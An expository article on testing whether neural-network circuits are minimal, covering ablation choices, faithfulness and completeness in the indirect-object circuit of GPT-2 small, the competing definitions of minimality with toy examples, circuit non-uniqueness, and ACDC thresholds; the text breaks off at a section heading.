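# Testing whether a neural network circuit is minimal: single-component tests, thresholds and jointly necessary components

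## Circuits, ablation and the indirect-object example

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Much of the work consists of finding circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers claim each carry out one behaviour, such as adding two numbers or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. A circuit is minimal if the behaviour needs every part of it. Researchers usually check this by disabling one part at a time and seeing whether performance drops. That check can give wrong answers when parts duplicate each other's work, offset each other, or each contribute only a little.

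### A transformer as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A fixed formula then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

Between input and output, the model keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Two kinds of component write to it. Attention heads move information between positions: a head at one position weighs up the earlier positions, gathers information from them and adds the result to the stream. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the vector at each position separately. Leaving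 aside a normalisation step, the stream after the last layer $L$ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out in a form equivalent to

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_j a_{l,j} + m_l\Big),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector, $a_{l,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of that layer's MLP.

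Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so what a head adds in layer 2 is still there at layer 10, and any component in between can use it. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with an edge from each component to every later one that its output can reach. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 234 such components in Google's small Gemma 2 2B model and 1,188 in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs across 12 layers.

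A circuit C is a subset of this graph, and M is the whole model. What counts as a node is a matter of convention. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the first circuits connected features, or human-interpretable properties encoded in the network's activations, and that later work extended the term "circuit" to whole heads and MLPs. Some researchers work with single neurons, or keep and discard edges instead of nodes. "Component" can mean any of these, but a claim that a circuit is minimal holds only at the level at which someone tested it, because a head can be indispensable while much of what it computes is irrelevant to the task.

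### Ablation

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, or knocking it out. They run the model as usual but replace the component's output with a value that carries no information about the task. Several values could serve as the replacement.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is simple, but later components may depend on the average output of an earlier one as a constant offset, and removing that offset can disrupt computations unrelated to the task. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies across the set. If every reference sentence calls for a name, mean ablation removes the information about which name comes next but keeps the information that a name does. Resample ablation inserts the output that the component produced on another input, typically a version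 of the sentence altered so that the original answer no longer applies. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) adds a method that substitutes a constant found by optimisation instead of averaging.

The choice of ablation method can change which components count as necessary. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a two-layer transformer compiled from a known program, so the right answer is known in advance. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The model uses one of its connections only for token positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this position information with an identical copy, so the model still performs the task and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the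 connection looks essential. An earlier team had tested search algorithms that used resample ablation against a correct answer based on zero ablation, and the algorithms seemed to perform imperfectly. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation method for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly. A claim that a component is necessary is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the component.

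### Logit difference and F(C)

Measuring the effect of an ablation requires a score for the model's output. The next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". A suitable score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Here that is Mary's logit minus John's, so it is positive when the model prefers Mary. A difference of $d$ makes the right name $e^d$ times as probable as the wrong one, so a difference of 1 means about 2.7 times and a difference of 3 about 20 times.

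Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built their measure of a circuit on this score. Let $C(X)$ be the logits that come out on input $X$ when everything outside C is ablated, and let $f(C(X);X)$ be the resulting logit difference. The performance of the circuit is the average over the task's inputs:

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[f(C(X);X)\big].$$

The intact model's score is $F(M)$. For a set of components $K$, $F(M \setminus K)$ is the model's score with $K$ ablated, and $F(C \setminus K)$ is its score with both $K$ and everything outside $C$ ablated. Nearly every test of minimality compares such scores.

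### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of a task called indirect object identification. Two people appear in the opening clause, one of them appears again as the subject of the main clause, and the model must complete the sentence with the other's name. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on examples generated from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and F(M) was 3.56. A logit difference of 3.56 on a single prompt makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

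They ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name appears twice and none is the obvious answer. Averaging over the task's own sentences would have removed too little, because they all repeat a name and the model partly relies on that repetition. They worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that directly changed the output and then for heads that fed into those, and found 26 heads in seven classes.

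| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Link the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Produce a similar signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
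| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push down the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over from the name movers when these are knocked out |

Most of the table, read from top to bottom, describes a short algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The last two classes fit this algorithm less well, because one makes the right answer less likely and the other does little of the name-moving until another component stops working.

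The circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact throughout, reasoning that the task mostly requires moving information between token positions, which only attention heads do. "Everything outside C" therefore means the other heads, plus the circuit's 26 heads at token positions where the circuit assigns them no role.

GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, and the indirect-object circuit matters here mainly as the source of the criteria that later work adopted. Researchers still use the task. *MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes it with 43 templates and combines the scores of circuits of many sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues scored one circuit. Li and Subramani run the task on models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Few researchers now search for a circuit by hand. Current methods, as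 Barez and colleagues describe them, estimate the importance of all edges at once from gradients, learn which parts to discard, or trace features through the model for one prompt at a time.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model does. Wang and colleagues measured this by the gap between the model's score and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, which was 0.46 for their 26-head circuit. The circuit scores 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56. Many later procedures need a yes-or-no answer, so a faithfulness test sets a tolerance for the gap. This circuit would pass a test that allowed a 15% shortfall but fail one that allowed 10%.

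The 87% figure depends on how faithfulness is measured, as Miller and colleagues found by repeating the evaluation with small changes. Scores fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and also when they ablated the heads outside C at every token position while leaving those inside C intact everywhere. Scores rose when they ablated edges instead of whole heads, with a median well above 100% when they kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies. Averaging the percentage over prompts also gave a substantially higher figure than taking the percentage of the averages. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, so the circuit matches the model over the whole set but not on many single sentences. These results don't make the circuit wrong, but any judgement that a component is unnecessary "because faithfulness holds without it" depends on all of these choices.

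Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a circuit includes everything the model uses, as Wang and colleagues explain with a toy model. Suppose a model contains two identical and separate subcircuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gives the right answer if either of them works. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, even though it omits $C_2$.

They therefore added a second criterion, completeness: the circuit should contain every component the model uses for the behaviour, backups included. The test is to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and see whether they still agree. For every set $K$ of components in C, the incompleteness score

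$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. In the toy model, take $C = C_1$ and $K = C_1$. Nothing is left of the circuit, while the model carries on with $C_2$, and the large difference gives the omission away.

Real data show why the second criterion is worth having. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive one that lacks the backup and negative heads and some of the duplicate token and induction heads. It has 13 heads, half as many, and its gap to the model is only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it beats the larger circuit. Knocking out random sets or whole classes of heads exposed it, because the model then kept far more of its performance than the naive circuit did. The 26-head circuit held up under both of those checks. It did not hold up when Wang and colleagues chose $K$ one head at a time so as to make the disagreement as large as possible: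 the worst incompleteness score was 3.09, against a full score of 3.56. By its authors' own test, then, the best-known circuit in the field is incomplete. (Barez and colleagues use "completeness" in a different sense, for the share of a behaviour that the identified components account for.)

### What minimality adds

A circuit can be faithful and complete even if it includes unnecessary components. The whole model, for example, meets both criteria by definition, because it matches itself whichever components are ablated, but it explains nothing. Minimality rules out unnecessary components by requiring that each component in the circuit do something the behaviour needs.

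One reason to want a minimal circuit is that each additional component makes the circuit harder to explain and the explanation harder to check. Wang and colleagues could describe their circuit as a three-step algorithm by looking at what each class of heads attends to and what it writes. The other reason is that listing a head in a circuit implies that the head takes part, which is false if the head is idle, however well the circuit scores. People are also good at finding a plausible role for a component once they believe it has one. Wang and colleagues saw their minimality check partly as a safeguard against interpreting irrelevant nodes.

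Researchers often do not test whether a circuit is minimal. Barez and colleagues describe one main line of circuit research as a search for minimal sets of components sufficient to reproduce a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) are more guarded in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to the standard experiments. They say that researchers typically test whether a collection of components is sufficient and do not claim that it is the smallest one.

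A minimal circuit also need not be specific to its task, because a component can be necessary for one task by being necessary for nearly all of them. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. They compared the drop in a task's accuracy when they ablated its own circuit with the drop when they ablated another task's circuit. The two drops differed by an average of 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs.

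Even the weaker property is hard to establish, as the MLPs of GPT-2 small show. Wang and colleagues knocked them out one at a time and found that, apart from the first, none seemed to matter much to the indirect-object task. But when they knocked out the other eleven together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that the wrong name now had a higher logit than the right one. The model therefore needs at least some of these MLPs for the task, although the individual knockouts had made each look dispensable. Testing every combination would settle such cases, but 26 heads already have about 67 million subsets, and the 144 heads of the full model have more than $10^{43}$. When the parts of a circuit can stand in for one another, showing that every part is needed therefore requires another method.

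## Choosing a definition of minimality

The toy model with two identical subcircuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, still works if either one is removed, but not if both are. A circuit that includes both could count as minimal, because the model uses both, or as too large, because one would be enough. Researchers have adopted definitions that support each answer, so the same circuit can be minimal under one definition but not under another.

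### Necessary in some context

Wang and colleagues chose a definition that keeps both subcircuits. It asks whether the score depends on a component once certain other components are gone. For every component $v$ in C there must be a context set $K$, made up of other components of C, for which the minimality score

$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

is large. The score compares two damaged circuits that differ only in $v$. If $K$ is empty, it is simply the effect of removing $v$ from the intact circuit.

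The toy model shows why the context set matters. An OR operation combines the results of $C_1$ and $C_2$, and each subcircuit fails if any of its components is missing. Let $C$ contain both subcircuits, let $v$ be a component of $C_1$, and let the score be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Knocked out | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | works | works | 1 |
| $v$ | fails | works | 1 |
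| $C_2$ | works | fails | 1 |
| $C_2$ and $v$ | fails | fails | 0 |

With $K$ empty, the minimality score of $v$ is the difference between the first two rows, which is 0. With $K = C_2$, it is the difference between the last two rows, which is 1. The same argument works for components of $C_2$ with $K = C_1$, so every component passes and the full circuit is minimal.

The formula in the paper's running text contains a misprint. It compares $F(C \setminus \{v\})$, where only $v$ is removed, with $F(C \setminus K)$, where only $K$ is removed. In the OR example both values of $F$ are 1, so $v$ would wrongly look idle. An idle component could also get a high minimality score if $K$ included something vital. The caption of the paper's plot of minimality scores has the correct formula, and the worked example follows it.

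For most heads in the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues took $K$ to be the rest of the head's class. They chose $K$ more carefully for some heads. For one induction head, they first knocked out the two negative name movers, which raised the circuit's score to 4.07. Removing the induction head then lowered the score to 3.33.

A component that passes this test affects the score in some context, but the behaviour may not need it. Two of the backup name movers pass by changing the score from 0.45 to 0.41, and their effect was measurable only after the circuit had lost most of its performance (it scores 3.10 when intact). Because the formula takes an absolute value, a component can also pass by hurting performance. With the other two name movers gone, removing the third raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

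It is also easier to confirm than to refute. A single suitable $K$ proves that a head passes, but to show that a head fails, one must rule out every context set. With 25 other heads in the circuit, there are about 34 million of these sets.

### Four definitions based on faithfulness

Another family of definitions is based on whether the circuit would still be faithful if it were smaller. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) sets out four, each stricter than the one before. All four require C to pass a given yes-or-no faithfulness test.

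- C is **quasi-minimal** if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues take this notion from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham.
- C is **locally minimal** if removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
- C is **subset-minimal** if removing any non-empty set of components makes it unfaithful. The printed definition omits "non-empty". Read literally, no circuit could satisfy it, because removing nothing from a faithful circuit leaves it faithful.
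- C is a **smallest circuit** if no faithful circuit has fewer components. Hadad and colleagues call this cardinally minimal.

Every smallest circuit is subset-minimal, because any faithful circuit strictly inside it would be smaller. Every subset-minimal circuit is locally minimal, and every locally minimal circuit is quasi-minimal. A six-node example in the paper shows that none of the converses holds.

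The example uses exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. It follows that $x \oplus x = 0$ and $x \oplus 0 = x$. The network takes two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its nodes compute

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The output is the exclusive or of all six nodes. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do the two copies of $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ contributes nothing, so the network outputs $x_2$. Knocking out a node sets it to 0, which removes it from the exclusive or. A circuit is faithful if it outputs $x_2$ for all four combinations of inputs.

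The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ computes $x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1 = x_2$. Without $v_1$ it outputs 0, and without $v_2$ or $v_3$ it outputs $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Removing any single node changes the output, so the circuit is locally minimal. But removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves the output unchanged, because they only cancel each other. Someone who tested the nodes one at a time would wrongly conclude that all three were necessary.

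The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. It is subset-minimal because no proper subset of it computes $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ computes the same function with one node, but pruning $\{v_2, v_4\}$ cannot produce it because $v_1$ is not in $\{v_2, v_4\}$.

Hadad and colleagues give $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ as an example of a quasi-minimal circuit. It is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five nodes changes the output. The whole six-node network shows the difference between the two definitions better. It is quasi-minimal, since removing $v_1$ breaks it, but it is not locally minimal, since removing $v_6$ does no harm.

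The network is small enough to count every case. Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 are faithful.

| Definition | Circuits that satisfy it | Which they are |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | Every faithful circuit |
| Locally minimal | 8 | Every faithful circuit without $v_6$ |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | $\{v_1\}$, $\{v_2,v_4\}$, $\{v_2,v_5\}$, $\{v_3,v_4\}$, $\{v_3,v_5\}$ |
| Smallest | 1 | $\{v_1\}$ |

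Here the weakest definition excludes nothing, and local minimality excludes only the circuits that contain a node with no function at all.

The gap between local and subset-minimality appears with ordinary ReLU units as well as with exclusive or. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x$, with one hidden unit for each term. On inputs between 0 and 1 it outputs $x$. Removing any one unit changes the output, so the network is locally minimal, but removing both ReLU units together leaves the output unchanged. Any number of these cancelling pairs can be added. With $m$ pairs, the locally minimal circuit has $2m + 1$ hidden units, although one is enough.

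Every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal if the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose a faithful circuit stays faithful after a group of components is removed. Under a monotone test, it would still be faithful with all but one of them put back, so that one component could have been removed alone and the circuit was not locally minimal. This argument does not apply to the exclusive-or example because $\{v_1\}$ is faithful but $\{v_1, v_2\}$ is not, so the test is not monotone.

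All four definitions require a circuit to pass the faithfulness test, so they depend on that test's arbitrary tolerance. The indirect-object circuit passes with a tolerance of 15% but fails with 10%, and if it fails, it cannot be minimal under any of the four definitions, whatever its individual heads do. Wang and colleagues' criterion doesn't need this tolerance because it uses only changes in the score, but someone still has to decide how large a change must be to count.

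### What the circuit is for

The OR model shows how much the two approaches can differ. By Wang and colleagues' standards, the circuit containing both $C_1$ and $C_2$ is faithful, complete and minimal. But it is not even quasi-minimal by Hadad and colleagues' standards, because it stays faithful when any single component is removed. Their smallest circuit is $C_1$ alone or $C_2$ alone, which is faithful and has no unnecessary components but is not complete.

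Both answers are valid because the definitions serve different purposes. A smallest faithful circuit, which keeps only one of the two backups, suits someone who wants the simplest mechanism that can produce the behaviour, while someone who wants to know what the model uses needs both. Disabling the behaviour also requires knowing both. Ablating $C_1$ alone leaves the model working through $C_2$, so a circuit that is minimal for faithfulness omits a component that must be ablated. For the same reason, predicting how the model will respond to damage requires including both backups.

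In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) draw the same distinction in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A circuit is necessary if ablating it from the full model breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour with everything else ablated. A circuit that duplicates work done elsewhere in the model is sufficient but not necessary. A circuit that performs just one step of the behaviour is necessary but not sufficient if nothing else in the model performs that step. In the OR model, $C_1$ is sufficient but not necessary. The two subcircuits together are both necessary and sufficient, but they include components that a smallest circuit would leave out.

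Requiring completeness determines whether a circuit should include backups, but not whether it should include components that cancel. In the exclusive-or network, the nodes outside any faithful circuit always combine to 0. Knocking out the same nodes in the circuit and in the model therefore leaves their outputs equal, so every faithful circuit passes the completeness test, including $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$. Every node in the five-node circuit also passes Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion with an empty context set, because removing it makes the output wrong for half of the inputs. Their three criteria together thus accept both a one-node circuit and a five-node circuit for the same behaviour. Whether to include the cancelling pairs again depends on the purpose. They are part of what the network computes, and removing just one node of a pair damages the output, but the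 output does not require them.

Anyone who claims that a circuit is minimal therefore needs to specify two things besides the score and ablation. The first is whether the circuit should preserve only the behaviour or also how the model behaves when damaged. The second is whether the claim is about individual components, groups of components, or all possible circuits.

### Minimality as a number

In some papers, "minimality" means only the size of a circuit. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy that removes edges from the graph of GPT-2 small until a compact, faithful circuit remains. Khadka reports minimality as the number of edges the circuit retains, so lower is better, and compares circuits at matched faithfulness because a circuit can always be made smaller by making it less faithful.

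An edge count can rank two circuits, but it cannot show that either is free of idle edges. Khadka applied the trained policy to a simple reasoning task in which the model must complete a chain of statements about what is true. Without further training, the policy returned a circuit of 1,175 edges. After a short round of additional training, it returned one of 290 edges that was also more faithful, scoring 0.920 against 0.826 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The first circuit was therefore far larger than it had to be, and the second may also be larger than necessary.

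Khadka also ran two controls. Ablating the whole circuit made the behaviour collapse, and replacing the circuit with a random one of equal size gave an unfaithful result. Both controls test the circuit as a whole, so a circuit with a hundred edges that contribute nothing could also pass them.

Chang and Bergen also use "minimal" mainly to describe size. They looked for the parameters that a language model uses to predict the next token from the current token alone, which is about the simplest prediction it can make. They trained a mask over the parameters with a penalty for each one kept. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings reproduced these predictions closely, with a correlation of 0.959. Ablating such subnetworks severely damaged the models. Chang and Bergen call them a minimal subset that is both necessary and sufficient, but this describes the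 subset as a whole. The penalty pushes the mask towards small subsets but doesn't guarantee that each remaining parameter is necessary, and the number that remain depends partly on how strong the researchers make the penalty. They also use "minimal circuit" in a second sense, proposing the subnetwork as a base on which to build more complex circuits, instead of starting from an empty model.

### Whether a minimal circuit is unique

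A task can have more than one minimal circuit, although researchers commonly write of "the circuit" for it. In the toy examples, the OR model has two smallest circuits, which share no components. The exclusive-or network has five subset-minimal circuits. The smallest is $\{v_1\}$, and the other four do not contain $v_1$. How often trained networks have several minimal circuits is an empirical question.

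In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, and asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability determine a unique explanation of a fixed behaviour. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine its parameters uniquely.

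In their main example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or. They then enumerated all its circuits, treating each circuit as a subset of the neurons and connections. They deleted everything outside each circuit and ran the circuit on its own. They called a circuit perfect if it made no errors on the validation data, and they found 85 perfect circuits in this one network.

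They repeated the search on many small networks trained on simple logical functions and found an average of 52.3 perfect circuits per network, or 28.6 when they added random noise to the training inputs. To keep the search manageable, they skipped circuits that retained most of the network, so the totals for these networks are lower bounds. Once the permitted training error was reasonably low, lowering it further had no significant effect on the number of circuits. This suggests that the networks did not have many circuits merely because training stopped before they had learned their functions exactly.

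Méloux and colleagues got a similar result with a larger network, which they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It has two hidden layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three. This network has too many circuits to enumerate, so they searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into each of these, so the full network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

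The paper also reports much larger numbers, which count the possible interpretations of a known circuit. For example, the same neuron may be interpreted as an AND gate or an OR gate. The 85 circuits in the main example had about 536 interpretations each on average. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. It fell when the networks had to learn several functions at once, at least up to four. This is some reason for caution about extrapolating from small single-task networks to language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks.

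Méloux and colleagues counted every perfect circuit, including any that consist of a smaller perfect circuit plus idle parts, so their results do not show how many circuits are *minimal*. In the exclusive-or network of Hadad and colleagues, only five of the 16 faithful circuits are subset-minimal, and only one of those is the smallest. Some of the 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted may likewise contain idle parts. Méloux and colleagues do consider preferring the sparsest circuit, but report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question, reasonably, why an entirely different candidate should be rejected merely because it has one more node.

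In 2025 it was an open question whether the problem extends to language models. Méloux and colleagues argued that anyone who expected it to disappear in larger models would have to show why. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and finds evidence that circuits are not unique there either. It examines connections between whole components and leaves open whether circuits built from learned, interpretable features have the same problem.

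*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) bears more directly on minimality because it tests every subset of each reported group of neurons. It studies pre-trained language models from three families answering questions in ordinary language. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This suggests that uniqueness depends on the prompt, so a group of neurons might be the only one that works for an easy question but one of several for a hard one. Zero ablation and resample ablation also gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so the result of even a search of every subset depends on the choice of ablation.

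Méloux and colleagues are undecided about how much uniqueness matters. If an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help someone control it, several can be equally good, and it is enough to state that aim openly. If an explanation is meant to reveal how the model really works, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every component it leaves out. This requirement resembles completeness more than minimality, since a circuit could not omit $C_2$ merely because $C_1$ is enough.

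The issue matters more when someone presents a circuit as evidence, for instance in a safety assessment. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) builds on the finding that explanations need not be unique and examines what follows when a developer submits one of them. It varies the analysis across choices that a competent researcher could defend and concludes that circuit-level evidence is not robust to these choices. An assessor who receives a circuit described as minimal would therefore need to know whether other circuits also passed the test, and why the developer chose to report this one.

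## Removing one component at a time and setting the threshold

Local minimality is cheap to check, since a circuit with $n$ components needs only $n$ removals. The usual check is the single-removal test: a researcher ablates one component $v$, leaves the others in place, and calls $v$ necessary if

$$\big|F(S) - F(S \setminus \{v\})\big| > t,$$

where $S$ is the set of working components at the start and $t$ is the threshold. Before running it, someone has to choose $S$, the ablation value, the score, whether the direction of the change matters, the number of prompts, and $t$. Any of these choices can change which components count as necessary.

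### Choices before the threshold

The starting set $S$ can be the whole model $M$ or the circuit $C$. Removing $v$ from $M$ tests whether the behaviour persists when all other components, including backups, still work, while removing it from $C$ tests whether the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit is already ablated. In the toy model with two interchangeable subcircuits, a component of $C_1$ is unnecessary in $M$, because $C_2$ can still produce the behaviour, but necessary in the circuit $C = C_1$. Local minimality is a claim about the circuit, so the test for it should start from $C$. Starting from $M$ is more informative for someone who wants to disable the behaviour.

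The researcher can also keep $S$ fixed or let it shrink. If $S$ is fixed, the researcher restores each component before removing the next, so the tests don't show that all the components that fail can be deleted together. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. In indirect-object circuits from models without this training, the median share of edges that mattered individually was 0%, so deleting every edge that failed would have left nothing of the median circuit. Training raised the median share to 15%. If $S$ shrinks, each deletion is permanent and later tests take it into account, but the result can depend on the order of the deletions.

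The choice of ablation value involves a trade-off. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer values taken from another input, citing the argument that zeros and averages push the model into states that real inputs do not produce. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) discusses similar objections to mean ablation but still uses it, claiming that it leads to much more complete circuits. This is probably because a closely matched prompt shares most of its content with the original, so components that handle only the shared content seem unnecessary. Averaging over varied text removes that content too.

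As for the score, the logit difference is easy to interpret but covers only two tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares complete probability distributions. If the intact model gives token $y$ the probability $p(y)$ and the ablated model gives it $q(y)$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

A divergence between the distributions is 0 when they agree and positive otherwise, and it can be computed without specifying a right answer. Accuracy is much coarser, because a removal that cuts the logit difference on a prompt from 3 to 0.5 doesn't change which of the two names the model prefers.

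A test can count only drops in the score (a signed test) or changes in either direction (an absolute test). The indirect-object circuit scores higher without its two negative name movers, so a signed test would remove them and an absolute test would keep them. Conmy and colleagues could not recover these heads when they searched for circuits with a high logit difference. The choice of test depends on whether the goal is to find everything that influences the behaviour or only what helps it.

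The number of prompts limits how small an effect the test can detect. Suppose the effect of removing a component has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average effect is 0.05 logits. This is larger than 0.036 logits, which is about 1% of GPT-2 small's score on the indirect-object task. Reducing the 95% margin of error to that level would take about 760 prompts. Using separate prompts to find and test a circuit also helps, because a component that looks important by chance in one set will probably not look important in the other. Li and Subramani found their circuits with 1,000 prompts per task and measured the effects of ablation on 200 others.

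### A fixed share of the score

The simplest threshold is a percentage of the model's score, such as the 1% that Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object heads. A percentage is easy to state and compare across tasks, but there is usually no argument for choosing one figure over another.

Some researchers set the percentage for the whole circuit instead. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) follows earlier work in calling a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between the model's score on normal and corrupted inputs. Under a rule like this, a component is necessary if removing it takes the circuit below 85%. The same component could therefore be necessary in one circuit but not in another, depending on how far above 85% each circuit starts. A circuit that recovers 99% can lose a component worth 13 percentage points and still pass, while a circuit that recovers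 86% fails if it loses one worth 2.

A percentage also needs a zero point. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the score that remains when every node is ablated, written $m(\varnothing)$, and defines faithfulness, averaged over the data, as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

The indirect-object circuit's 87% is 3.10/3.56, which counts a score of 0 as 0%. If the fully ablated model scored 1 and that score counted as 0% instead, the circuit would get 2.10/2.56, or 82%, and fail an 85% test.

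### The tolerance in ACDC

Conmy and colleagues built the single-removal test into a search algorithm called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It works on edges, and its threshold is a tolerance $\tau$ on the KL divergence. The researcher supplies normal prompts, matching corrupted prompts and a value of $\tau$. The algorithm starts with the whole graph $G$ as its current circuit $H$ and proceeds as follows:

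1. Take the next node $v$, beginning with the output and working back towards the input.
2. For each remaining edge into $v$, replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Call the resulting circuit $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. Delete the edge permanently if $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$.
4. Stop after visiting every node.

Each test compares against the current circuit, so it measures only the additional damage from deleting an edge. The rule takes the sign of the change into account, so it removes any edge whose deletion brings the circuit's output closer to the model's, whatever the value of $\tau$.

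A larger $\tau$ generally gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely. Researchers run ACDC with many values of $\tau$ to see how the number of edges trades off against the divergence. For the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, Conmy and colleagues report a circuit of 68 edges out of about 32,000. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The hand-built indirect-object circuit, written out as edges, has 1,041.

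In transformers compiled from known programs, the value of $\tau$ can be irrelevant. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered the correct circuit at every $\tau$ above 0, as expected if the idle edges had no effect. Trained models don't separate used edges from idle ones this cleanly. ACDC found the negative name movers only when $\tau$ was very small, so the threshold alone determined whether the circuit included these heads.

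The tolerance $\tau$ limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. The divergence starts at 0 and each deletion adds less than $\tau$, so after $r$ deletions it is below $r\tau$. With $\tau = 0.01$ and 30,000 deletions, that allows a divergence of almost 300, which is too large for the bound to be useful. Researchers therefore have to measure the final circuit's faithfulness separately.

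Conmy and colleagues found in one experiment that the result can also depend on the order in which ACDC tries the edges. Deleting one edge can make another matter more, which is also why a larger $\tau$ may not give a smaller circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that repeated runs on the same kind of input returned different edges that worked equally well. It attributes this to small differences in the prompts, which determine which route is deleted when a computation can take several. It suggests keeping only the edges that most runs select. This gives a stable circuit, but two interchangeable edges could both be dropped if each appears in fewer than half of the runs.

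### A threshold based on random edges

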